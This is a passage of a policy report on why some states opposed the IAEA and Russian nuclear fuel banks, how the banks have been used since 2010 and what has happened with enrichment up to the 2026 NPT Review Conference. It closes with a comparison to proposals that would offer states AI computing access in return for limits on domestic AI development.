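Sonjica also argued that making fuel at home would create jobs and let the country pay for it in its own currency, according to the Mail & Guardian. Van Wyk (2013) saw a wider trend of resource nationalism in South African diplomacy, especially over uranium. Leslie Gumbi was thus defending existing government policy when demanding that multilateral schemes not "even hint" that states ought to forgo making fuel.

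As a candidate to succeed ElBaradei in May 2009, Abdul Minty made a more personal case. He told the Board about preparing for a school debate on nuclear fission in Johannesburg in 1957. The books he needed were in the city hall, which he could not enter because he was not white, so he sat on the pavement for three afternoons while a white teacher brought them out to him. He concluded that "nobody should be deprived of nuclear knowledge" (*Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty*), but did not mention the fuel schemes.

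In the same speech Minty recalled campaigning from the 1960s to the 1980s against nuclear collaboration with his own country's apartheid government. Trying to deny that government nuclear technology is compatible with defending other states' access if a state can forfeit access through its conduct but not through its poverty or its late start in nuclear technology. Gumbi took a similar position when reporting concerns that the schemes might reward states outside the treaty. The distinction between conduct and circumstances also explains how South Africa could urge Iran at the 2009 General Conference to obey the Security Council's binding resolutions while insisting on Iran's right to peaceful technology.

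South Africa has not built an enrichment plant. The state electricity company, Eskom, cancelled a purchase of new reactors in December 2008 because of the cost, and the country still has only the two reactors at Koeberg, which provided 3% of its electricity in 2024. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Africa* reports a plan for 5.2 gigawatts of new capacity by 2039. Together with Koeberg, the new reactors would need about 740,000 SWU a year, nearly four times present demand and perhaps enough to justify a modest national plant. Officials speak as if the government had already decided to build one. One told an industry meeting that the aim was for South Africa to become "self-sufficient in all the nuclear value chain", according to World Nuclear News' *South Africa 'aims to be self-sufficient across nuclear value chain'*.

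Private companies may bring enrichment back sooner. In 2025 the American reactor company TerraPower agreed to help finance an enrichment plant that ASP Isotopes wants to build at Pelindaba, the site of Necsa's research reactor. The plant would produce mainly for export, so it would be a commercial venture rather than a response to insecure supply.

South Africa's diplomatic position has hardly changed. In July 2025 its foreign minister, Lamola, urged the suppliers in *Nuclear Suppliers Group Plenary meeting* to resist "unwarranted restrictions and conditionalities" on developing countries. In March 2026 the electricity minister, Kgosientsho Ramokgopa, asked countries selling reactors to include skills transfer, which a fuel bank does not provide, and work for local industry.

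### Egypt

Egypt had little nuclear industry to defend, and because it was still planning its first nuclear power plant, it was the kind of customer the sponsors had in mind. It had two research reactors, the larger of them a 22-megawatt reactor that Argentina supplied. President Hosni Mubarak revived plans for power reactors in October 2007, and in June 2009 Egypt hired consultants for the first plant.

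Egypt's electricity minister, Hassan Younis, described the country's reactor plans at some length at the General Conference in September 2009 but did not mention fuel assurances, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Meeting* (2010). He complained about unequal treatment, saying that comprehensive safeguards did not apply to states outside the treaty and that nobody seriously monitored whether the nuclear-weapon states were disarming. He also said that the Additional Protocol was voluntary and that governments should not try to make it universal until every country had accepted comprehensive safeguards.

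That last condition was mainly about Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. In 1995 Egypt agreed not to block the treaty's indefinite extension in return for a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The zone was never created, so Egypt had given up its best leverage for an unfulfilled promise. It has since been reluctant to accept any further non-proliferation commitment while Israel stays outside the treaty. Egypt has also refused to join the treaty banning chemical weapons, for much the same reason. Because chemical weapons have nothing to do with enrichment, this refusal is strong evidence that Egypt's policy is based on Israel's position and not on nuclear plans of its own.

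Egypt's policy was to trade every concession for steps by Israel, but this does not fully explain why it opposed the fuel bank, which required no commitment from Egypt. The rest of the explanation is that Egypt feared the precedent, and its foreign minister did count the bank among the new restrictions he opposed. If multilateral supply became the normal way for newcomers to get fuel, Egypt would have given up something in practice while Israel gave up nothing. This was unlikely, since a small store of uranium was a weak basis for a new norm, but under Egypt's policy even a small concession was a loss if it got nothing from Israel in return.

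Other governments without enrichment plants reasoned similarly. The delegate of Algeria, which also had no power reactor, told the same conference that the multilateral proposals seemed likely to create a new division between states with nuclear technology and those without it. The delegate said this could lead to a reinterpretation of Article IV, which would be unacceptable after the "enormous concession" that states had made by renouncing nuclear weapons.

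Egypt has since arranged its fuel supply through an ordinary contract. In July 2022 Russia's Rosatom started building the first of four 1,200-megawatt reactors at El Dabaa, on the Mediterranean coast. Rosatom is due to supply fuel for all four throughout their working lives. Builders installed the first reactor's pressure vessel in November 2025, and Egypt hopes to start that reactor in 2028. The four reactors will need about 96 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year, which is more than the IAEA bank's whole stock. Egypt has accepted dependence on a single supplier, but it still defends a right to enrich uranium, which it has made no visible move to use.

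### Which explanations fit

Energy security is the explanation governments prefer to give, but it fits these four cases worst. Brazil's Resende plant met only a small part of the country's needs, Argentina's power reactors used very little enriched uranium, and Egypt arranged to get all its fuel from Russia. South Africa had a real concern about supply, but it kept buying from abroad for the next decade and a half without building a plant. At most, a small plant like Resende provides a different kind of insurance by preserving the skills a country would need to expand production in a crisis.

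Commercial interest is a better explanation. South Africa said openly that it wanted the profit from enriching its own uranium, and Argentina had reactors to sell. But Canada and Australia also had uranium and had shown interest in enriching it, and both voted for the Russian reserve. According to Pretorius, Canada, Spain, South Korea, the Netherlands and Switzerland all worried that tighter export rules would harm their industries or the rights of non-nuclear states. They raised these concerns in the suppliers' group, whose rules could block a sale, and saw no need to oppose a fuel bank, which could not. Most of them were American allies and could expect the United States to treat them well. Brazil and Argentina had less reason to expect this after their experience in the 1970s.

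Prestige is difficult to test as a motive because governments seldom cite it. Januário describes nuclear technology as a "passport to the big boys' club" for South America, and Argentina's decision to restart an obsolete plant is easier to explain by status than by money. Status also brings concrete benefits, such as a claim to a designated seat on the IAEA's Board. Egypt had no plant to gain status from, but it could gain some as a leader of the Arab and non-aligned states. That gave it a reason to speak up but does not explain why it chose this subject.

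The wish to keep open the option of a bomb is a plausible motive, since three of the four had done secret nuclear work with possible military uses. If Brazil rearranged the centrifuges at Resende, the plant's 2022 capacity would be enough to make highly enriched uranium for eight or nine bombs a year, and World Politics Review described a restart of Brazil's weapons programme as possible. But Brazil lets Argentine and IAEA inspectors into the plant, and it has no enemy that would justify the cost of a bomb. The motive is even less likely for South Africa, which accepted the most intrusive inspections available and whose old stock of highly enriched uranium was a shorter route to a bomb than any new plant. Egypt is harder to judge. Younis told the General Conference that Israel's arsenal "entitled the other States to seek some means of countering the threat", and Egypt had failed to declare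 some past experiments. But it has not tried to acquire enrichment, so any military option it was protecting was very distant.

Principle explains the positions that the other motives do not, chiefly South Africa's on the Additional Protocol and Egypt's on the fuel bank, since neither government stood to lose anything material. But principle alone did not lead states to vote no. Switzerland told the same General Conference that states with sensitive technology must not curb the progress of others "on the pretext of combating nuclear proliferation", and complained of double standards over India, but then voted for the Russian reserve. Argentina and Brazil stopped blocking a rule they called discriminatory once it was changed to accommodate them.

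Unlike Switzerland, the opponents had something to bargain for. Brazil wanted a timetable for disarmament, South Africa wanted a share of the enrichment business and a part in drafting the schemes, and Argentina wanted the freedom to sell nuclear technology as an equal. The sponsors could have met some of these wishes, and South Africa did get more consultation before the 2010 vote. But the sponsors had nothing comparable to offer Egypt, because it wanted Israel to join the treaty in return, and no fuel supplier could deliver that.

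## Use of the fuel banks and the spread of enrichment since 2010

No state is known to have taken uranium from either fuel bank, and few governments have started to enrich since the Board approved them. Supporters and critics had both expected the banks to have more effect. *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* (Harvey, 2010) suggested that a guaranteed reserve could make national enrichment plants seem less necessary, though few states, or none, might join. Critics expected the banks to be a first step towards restrictions on enrichment.

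### The IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's bank took nine years to open. Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in August 2015, and the store at the Ulba plant opened empty in 2017. According to Jawerth's IAEA article *Fully Stocked and Operational*, the work included a legal framework with Kazakhstan and the plant's operator, stronger Kazakh regulations, and transit agreements with China and Russia. The French company Orano delivered 32 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride in October 2019, and Kazakhstan's state company Kazatomprom delivered another 28 that December. The 60 cylinders hold 90 tonnes of LEU, which filled the store.

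The bank is less independent of the large suppliers than its ownership suggests. Kazatomprom's uranium was enriched in Russia, and Orano's cylinders went by ship to Russia and then by train. The IAEA expects to use the same route for deliveries. A country that had lost its fuel supply in a dispute with Russia might therefore need Russia or China to let the replacement through.

Other donors gave $150 million, and Kazakhstan added $400,000 and its services as host, according to JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency. The Express Tribune reported an early IAEA estimate that the $150 million would buy the uranium and run the bank for ten years. The IAEA later expected the money to last until 2036. At 2018 and 2019 prices, the bank's 90 tonnes of uranium would have cost around $100 million. That leaves about $50 million for the building, transport and some 17 years of operation, which suggests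 a running cost of less than $3 million a year, though this is only a rough estimate.

The stock has become much more valuable since the IAEA bought it. Enrichment cost about $40 per SWU at the time and more than $200 by late 2025. Uranium prices rose too, so replacing the 90 tonnes at late-2025 prices would cost something like $400 million. Customers must pay the full cost of restocking, so the bank protects them from a refusal to sell but not from high prices.

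The plant's operator told a Kazakh news agency that nobody had requested any of the uranium since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. According to Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025), an IAEA team inspected the store in September 2025 and was satisfied with its safety and security, though it recommended some improvements. In May 2026, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Offers the IAEA a Practical Option on Iran* (2026) still put the stock at 90 tonnes.

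The Russian reserve at Angarsk has been ready since December 2010. The IAEA's *Global Status of Front End Nuclear Fuel Cycle Inventories in 2023*, published in 2025, says that the process for withdrawing uranium "has not been put to the test" and puts the stock at 132 tonnes, slightly above the 120 tonnes in the original agreement. The United States also opened the national reserve it had promised in 2005, now called the American Assured Fuel Supply, which has held about 230 tonnes since 2011.

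Sponsors designed the reserves for rare emergencies, so not using them does not necessarily mean the reserves have failed. But since 2022 governments have faced the kind of political disruption the sponsors had in mind, and have dealt with it in other ways.

### How governments replaced Russian fuel

In 2023 Russia provided 27% of the enrichment that American reactor owners bought, almost as much as plants in the United States did. An American law banned imports of Russian enriched uranium from August 2024 until 2040, with waivers possible until 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia 'ready to keep supplying enriched uranium to USA'*. In November 2024 Russia restricted its exports to the United States, according to the WISE Uranium Project. The fuel-bank debates had hardly considered a supply dispute between governments on this scale. The United States could not have drawn on either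 bank, because both exclude nuclear-weapon states.

Several European countries were eligible to use the fuel banks and were more exposed to supply disruption, because their Russian-designed reactors had long depended on fuel from TVEL. The IAEA found that most of these reactors' owners built up stocks and looked for other suppliers, and that some paid for fuel twice while they did so. They mainly stored finished fuel assemblies, which the G-77 had complained the banks did not offer.

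Belarus went furthest in stockpiling fuel, ordering two spare cores for each of its two new Russian-built reactors. The operator spoke of having fuel for 10 to 12 years. The IAEA estimated that the fuel had cost more than $620 million by the end of 2023, over four times what donors gave for the IAEA's bank. Few countries new to nuclear power could afford a stock of that size.

The British Nuclear Fuel Assurance has no known users either, though Jawerth still listed it among the available schemes in 2021. Britain has since helped Ukraine buy enriched uranium by guaranteeing the financing, according to World Nuclear News' *UK to guarantee enriched uranium supplies to Ukraine*. Urenco had already agreed to supply Ukraine's nuclear company until 2035, but Ukraine needed credit. The 2011 assurance does not provide credit, only a promise that the supplier's government will not block the sale.

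### Which countries have changed course

Most of the growth in enrichment since 2010 has been in countries that already had it.

| Country | What changed after 2010 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Revealed a centrifuge plant in November 2010 and later expanded its capacity | Weapons, though it first spoke of reactor fuel |
| Iran | Raised enrichment to 20% in 2010 and 60% in 2021 | Research-reactor fuel at first, later leverage against sanctions and attacks |
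| Argentina | Restarted a small plant | Skills and status |
| Brazil | Added centrifuges at Resende | Fuel for power reactors and a planned submarine |
| China | Increased its capacity several times over | Its growing number of reactors |
| United States, France and the Urenco countries | Built new plants or enlarged old ones | Replacing old technology, then Russian supply |
| South Korea | Won American support in principle in November 2025 | Security of supply |
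| Saudi Arabia | Announced plans to enrich, but has no known plant | Income from its own uranium |
| United Arab Emirates | Kept the pledge it made in 2009 not to enrich | American cooperation and foreign trust |
| Taiwan | Promised not to enrich in a 2014 agreement with the United States | American cooperation |

None of these governments is known to have cited a fuel bank as its reason for giving up enrichment, or the banks' defects as its reason for starting. Very few newcomers began to enrich, and cheap fuel explains this better than the banks do, though the banks' supporters can cite it as evidence. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan closed its reactors, demand fell, and the price of enrichment dropped from about $150 per SWU to about $40. Egypt, Turkey, Bangladesh and Belarus bought reactors from Russia and arranged for Russia to supply the fuel as well. Newcomers therefore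 had little reason to build enrichment plants in those years, whether or not a fuel bank existed.

Interest in enrichment recovered with the price, even though the IAEA's bank was by then full. *From Nuclear Spring to Fuel-Cycle Bottlenecks* (Szegedi, 2026) attributes the pressure on fuel supply to plans for more reactors, dependence on Russia, and new reactor designs that need fuel enriched to higher levels. In January 2026 the American government allocated $2.7 billion to expand enrichment, according to Bellona, an environmental organisation. The banks' uranium is enriched to at most 4.95%, so it could not directly supply reactors that need 10 or 20%.

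The banks are also too small to have had much effect on these decisions. European reactors use about 2,170 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, by the IAEA's figures, so the bank in Kazakhstan would supply them for about two weeks.

South Korea and Jordan are particularly awkward cases for the supporters, because both backed the IAEA's bank in 2010 but still wanted to keep the option of enriching uranium. South Korea, which buys about 30% of its enriched uranium from Russia, has pressed Washington for permission to enrich its own. In a joint statement in November 2025, the United States said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. Jordan's talks with the United States on a nuclear agreement stalled because it refused to promise not to enrich. It has uranium deposits and did not want to give up the option of processing them.

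### The Emirati pledge and the Saudi talks

The United Arab Emirates is the supporters' best example of a newcomer choosing to rely on imported fuel. It announced in April 2008 that it would not enrich or reprocess, and this pledge became legally binding when its agreement with the United States took effect in December 2009. Emirati law also bans both activities. The United States could end cooperation if the Emirates broke the pledge.

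The Emirates made its pledge before the IAEA's bank existed and did not rely on the bank for fuel. In 2012 its nuclear company signed contracts worth about $3 billion with six suppliers of uranium, conversion and enrichment, including companies from Russia, France and the United States. The four South Korean reactors at Barakah, which now produce about a quarter of the country's electricity, need more LEU each year than the bank holds. The Emirates' experience shows that giving up enrichment can work for a rich buyer with several suppliers and a powerful ally.

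American officials called these terms the "gold standard" and hoped other countries would accept them. The Emirates also wanted others to accept them, because it did not want to be the only country in its region to have given up enrichment. The agreement therefore lets it ask for new terms if the United States offers a better deal to another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. After the 2015 nuclear deal left Iran with a limited enrichment programme, the Emirati ambassador reportedly told a senior American congressman that his country no longer felt bound by its promise. The embassy said the country's formal position had not changed, and the Emirates has not tried to enrich.

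Saudi Arabia has refused the Emirati terms for more than a decade. Its case is mainly commercial, and in January 2025 its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said that the country would enrich its uranium and sell it. It also has a strategic motive, since Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that it would quickly follow if Iran built a bomb. A fuel bank would not let Saudi Arabia profit from enrichment or match an Iranian bomb.

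In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia declared that they had completed negotiations on nuclear cooperation. In its summary, the White House promised strong non-proliferation standards but did not mention enrichment. Documents sent to Congress early in 2026 suggested that the draft agreement could allow some enrichment under additional inspections. If the final agreement allows it, the Emirates could ask to reopen its own agreement with the United States.

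The United States sought restrictions on enrichment country by country and relaxed its demands for valued partners. Critics of the fuel banks had expected supplier states to turn the voluntary schemes into a general restriction. The American approach gives them a different grievance, that access to enrichment depends on a government's relations with Washington, but it does not support their prediction about the banks, whose rules still do not require anyone to give up enrichment.

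### Iran and the limits of a fuel guarantee

The closest thing to a test of a fuel guarantee came in 2009, when Iran asked the IAEA to help it buy fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The reactor needed fuel enriched to almost 20%, which Argentina had last supplied in the 1990s. The United States, Russia and France offered an exchange in which Iran would send out 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium, Russia would enrich it further, and France would make it into fuel.

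Iran feared it would give up its uranium and never get the fuel, so it wanted the exchange to take place on its own territory. The other governments wanted the uranium out of Iran first, because it was enough for a bomb if enriched further. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20%, saying it needed to make the fuel itself. Three months later Brazil and Turkey persuaded it to deposit the 1,200 kilograms in Turkey. The United States rejected that deal, partly because Iran's stock had grown in the meantime and partly because Iran intended to keep enriching to 20%. The Security Council imposed new sanctions in June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against.

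The fuel banks would not have solved this problem, because neither stocks such fuel and Iran was ineligible anyway. Distrust was a greater obstacle than a shortage of uranium, since each side wanted the other to deliver first.

Sponsors of the IAEA's bank hoped it might still help with Iran. In 2014, during the negotiations in Vienna, NTI's *Open a Nuclear Fuel Bank* argued that the bank could reinforce an agreement. Negotiators reached one in 2015, four years before the bank had any uranium. The agreement capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% and limited its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms for 15 years. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if enriched further.

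The American argument against Iranian enrichment in 2025 resembled what critics of the fuel banks had feared, because it treated the availability of foreign fuel as a reason to give up national enrichment. In April Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that Iran could have a civil nuclear programme if it imported enriched uranium, as many countries did. But Rubio was referring to the ordinary market, which had existed long before the fuel banks, so he could have made the same argument even if the Board had rejected them all.

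### The proposed regional consortium

In the spring of 2025, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional consortium to enrich uranium, an idea that the Gulf monarchies had proposed in 2007. Iran had suggested a joint venture with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. At the end of May the United States sent Iran a written proposal through Oman. Its terms were never officially published, but according to press reports they included the following:

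- Iran, several of its neighbours and the United States would take part in a consortium, which the IAEA would monitor.
- Iran could continue to enrich to about 3% for a limited period while the partners set up the consortium.
- It would build no new enrichment plants and would stop work at its underground ones.
- Once the consortium was producing fuel, Iran would stop enriching on its own territory.

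The main disagreement was over where the plant would be. Iran was willing to consider a consortium on its own soil, where it would keep its engineers, its equipment and a recognised right to enrich. Foreign staff at such a plant would make cheating easier to notice, but Iran could expel them in a crisis and keep the centrifuges. A plant abroad would remove that danger, but Iran would then depend on it, as it had on Eurodif.

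President Trump publicly ruled out any Iranian enrichment on 2 June, contradicting the reported interim terms. Two days later Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the proposal and said enrichment was the key to the nuclear programme. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. IAEA inspectors later returned to facilities the attacks had not damaged. In February 2026 they still had no access to the bombed sites, and the Agency could not verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment, according to the Associated Press article *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

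The consortium came up again when talks resumed that month. Iranian officials said they could consider joining one and exporting or diluting part of their highly enriched uranium if the United States recognised Iran's right to enrich. American officials later said they had offered Iran free reactor fuel in return for giving up enrichment, and Iran had refused. If so, the offer was more generous than any fuel assurance the Board had approved, and it failed because Iran wanted recognition and its own plants as well as fuel. The refusal is also consistent with Iran wanting to keep a route to a bomb, and the two motives can't be told apart from the offer.

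Talks on 26 February ended without a breakthrough, as KIPRinform's *IAEA urges Iran to allow inspections of all nuclear sites* (2026) reported, and the United States and Israel launched air strikes two days later. In June the IAEA was still asking Iran to explain what had happened to its enriched uranium, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*.

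Kazakhstan has offered to take Iran's highly enriched uranium if there is a deal, IAEA chief Rafael Grossi told the Financial Times (Dawn, *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT*, 2026). Kazakhstan's experience with the fuel bank makes the offer more credible, but the bank could not take the material. The Times of Central Asia noted that the bank's legal framework covers only low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel, so Kazakhstan would need new agreements, new money and probably a separate building. As of December 2026, with the war still going on, neither the consortium nor the transfer had gone ahead.

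### The 2026 Review Conference

The war also dominated the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, which met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026. It ended without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said that more than one section of the eight-page draft had caused difficulties. He said that a very important reason for the failure was the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats quoted in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on keeping that language and Iran refused to accept it.

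Iran also objected that the final draft dropped an earlier condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. The omission bears on Article IV because a government may see less value in accepting inspections if other states can still bomb the inspected plants. Many states, including Western ones, replied that Iran was a poor example of a state honoring its commitments, because the IAEA's Board had found it in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025. They wanted the document to express concern about that finding.

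The Non-Aligned Movement nominated Iran as one of the conference's largely ceremonial vice-presidents, and the United States objected at length on the first day. But the delegations did agree in general terms on the treaty's three purposes, including peaceful nuclear energy under safeguards. Fuel assurances had little to do with the conference's failure, which was not a rejection of peaceful uses.

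The disagreement continued after the conference. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), a UNIDIR article published in November, counts peaceful uses among the treaty's main areas of division. No review conference has agreed on a final document since 2010, so that year's Action 58 remains the latest text on fuel assurances that all the parties have accepted.

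## Offers of remote computing access in return for restraint

Several writers on AI policy have proposed international agreements on AI chips that borrow from the nuclear regime. Under some, a state that accepted limits on its domestic AI development would get access to AI computing in return, much as the early fuel schemes offered reactor fuel to states that gave up enrichment. No government appears to have made such an offer in full as of December 2026, so any comparison with the fuel assurances is a projection. But governments already attach conditions to the sale and rental of AI chips, and some of these conditions resemble parts of the offer.

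### AI chips and who has them

AI computing capacity, or "compute", is the amount of calculation that a set of specialised chips can do. Developers need it to train a model, which means adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. They also need it for inference, which means running the finished model to answer questions or do work. The same chips can do both training and inference.

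Engineers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do at most about 10^15 FLOP a second. At half that speed, one H100 would have needed nearly 1,300 years to train GPT-4, and 10,000 would have needed about 46 days. Belfield thought that by 2030 the largest training runs could use tens of millions of such chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. A site of that size is hard to hide and beyond the means of most states.

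By Belfield's count, many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The most important companies in the chip industry are American, Taiwanese, Dutch, Japanese and South Korean.

Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data showing that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries. It also cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. In the survey's terms, countries with chips suited to training are the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to inference are the "Compute South", and the rest are "Compute Deserts". American companies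 own many of the data centres outside the United States, so a country can host one without controlling it.

A country can train its own model without thousands of chips. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimated that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable national model on H100 hardware costing $8 million to $14 million. Such a model would be far behind the leading ones, but the hardware would cost a tiny fraction of the price of a commercial enrichment plant.

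### Using chips in another country

A user with remote computing access rents chips in a foreign data centre, sends them data and a program over the internet, and receives the results. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes two kinds of rental. In one, the user uses the hardware directly and decides what to run on it, which suits skilled developers. In the other, the provider adds ready-made tools, so the user has less to manage but also less freedom.

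Many users don't need to own or rent chips, because they can send questions to a model that a company such as OpenAI runs on its own machines. In nuclear terms, renting chips is like sending uranium abroad for enrichment, and using a company's model is like importing electricity. Using a company's model is cheaper and simpler, but the company decides what the model will do.

A third option is to download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on local machines. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, and smaller ones run on ordinary servers. Gomes sees them as one of the main ways for poorer countries to gain their own AI capacity.

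The provider of a rented data centre can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed, and Dennis and colleagues list this control among the attractions of cloud computing for a donor. The provider also knows who holds the account, how many chips the customer is using and for how long.

### How an offer modelled on fuel assurances would work

An offer that followed the early fuel schemes, with their renunciation condition, would probably have five steps:

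1. A state promises not to build or host AI training facilities above an agreed size.
2. An international body, or the supplier states, certify that it is keeping the promise.
3. The state receives a quota of computing time on machines abroad, free or at a set price.
4. The provider checks who is using the quota and what they are doing with it.
5. If the state or its users break the terms, the provider reduces or ends the access.

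*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the strictest published limits. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, would ban more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit for any training run. At the same price per chip, the $8 million budget for a Brazilian or Mexican model would buy about 250 H100s, so even that modest project would have to move into a monitored facility.

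A quota large enough to be useful for inference is also large enough for a good deal of training, just as an enrichment plant that fuels one reactor could make material for many bombs. Suppose a country of moderate size receives the continuous use of 1,000 H100s, which would cost around $31 million to buy. Its hospitals, universities and ministries could run existing models on them all year. But if a user could link all 1,000 to train a model instead, the training run would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days and come close to the total used to train GPT-4 within a year.

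Checking the use of remote computing is easier than checking the use of centrifuges, though, because the supplier keeps the machines. It can limit how many chips one customer links together and look for the steady, tightly connected activity that training usually produces. Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The check doesn't reveal the content of the work to the auditor.

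Checking that a state has kept its promise not to build at home is harder, since it means finding chips that the government may want to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the international proposals depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run involved. It described the proposals as still at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage".

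For the last step, Gomes suggests penalties that rise with the offence. A first breach would bring closer monitoring and a demand to correct it, and if the breach continued, the state would lose its certification. Serious cases would go to an international enforcement body, and states could cut off access to shared computing. He modelled these penalties on the way the IAEA's Board reports violations to the Security Council.

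Interrupting remote computing access would affect users much sooner than interrupting nuclear fuel supplies. A reactor can run for a year or more on one load of fuel, and its owner can keep another load on site, but nobody can store computing time. Belfield adds that even chips are hard to stockpile, because newer generations soon make them uncompetitive.

The offer would also differ in purpose from the fuel banks that the IAEA's Board approved. Those were reserves for buyers whose ordinary supplier had failed, whereas a computing quota would be the ordinary supply. That makes it closer to the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership of 2006 in its original form. The computing equivalent of a fuel bank would be spare capacity for countries whose provider had cut them off.

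### Proposals that ask for restraint

Scher and colleagues come closest to proposing a full exchange of access for restraint. Their agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would accept the same limits as everyone else and together run its executive council. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal everywhere, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and some research would also be banned. Other states could receive "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" as an inducement to join, with sanctions as a fallback. The draft mentions this offer only briefly and sets no quota. The agreement would also let a country host a large data centre if inspectors could monitor it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

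Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty more directly. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not meet the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A state that met them would give up unsupervised development but keep its national capacity, because its reward would be chips that it could buy, own and build with. Belfield separately proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs in a joint project at secure sites, which is closer to multilateral enrichment than to a fuel bank.

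*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes three commitments. Members would regulate advanced AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits, especially with poorer members, and stop non-members from undercutting them. The benefits could include subsidised access to leading models, "dedicated inference capacity", help in building domestic capacity, or cash. States that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and software. O'Keefe does not ask members to give up national AI development, and helping them build domestic capacity would support it.

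He says benefits need to be useful to recipients and still safe if a recipient defects, because a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it had received. He does not say that remote access is the answer, but it fits this requirement well, since a state that left would have nothing to take with it.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, asks for a different kind of restraint. New chips would carry hardware that records large training runs, and a body similar to the IAEA would check the records. His initial rules would not limit what anyone could build. He wants regional organisations such as the African Union and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, to do some of the checking, so that poorer countries would not simply be subject to a system run by others.

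An Oxford group's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* also combines sharing with limits. It would redistribute economic gains and transfer technology while preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Preventing that spread is a narrower aim than stopping countries from hosting large computing facilities.

### Proposals that only share access

Other proposals do not require countries to renounce anything. At a UN internet governance meeting in June 2025, Fabio Steibel of ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, called for a "GAVI for AI", according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). GAVI is the alliance that has helped poorer countries get vaccines since 2000. A year earlier, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI had proposed a global fund whose purposes would include giving countries without enough computing power a share in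 common facilities.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends expanding public computing centres and giving them a mandate to serve developing countries. Independent reviewers would judge eligibility by a project's public benefit. The centres would also have to use open standards, so that users could move their work elsewhere. This is almost the reverse of a renunciation condition, since it aims to reduce dependence on any one supplier.

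Dennis and colleagues compare a shared pool of computing to CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members jointly pay for machines that none could easily afford alone. They add that leading states could make access conditional on joining safety agreements, and that a state confident of its share of the benefits might gain more by cutting its own AI investment than by joining a race. But they warn that offers that forbid recipients to develop competing models, or require them to use one company's cloud, could prevent a country from ever building its own capacity. A leading state might also break its promise after others had come to rely on it.

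The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, urged the United States to promote useful AI applications abroad, partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". This approach relies on persuasion and would not require any country to renounce anything. The sponsors of the IAEA's fuel bank similarly hoped that a good enough alternative would make national plants seem unnecessary.

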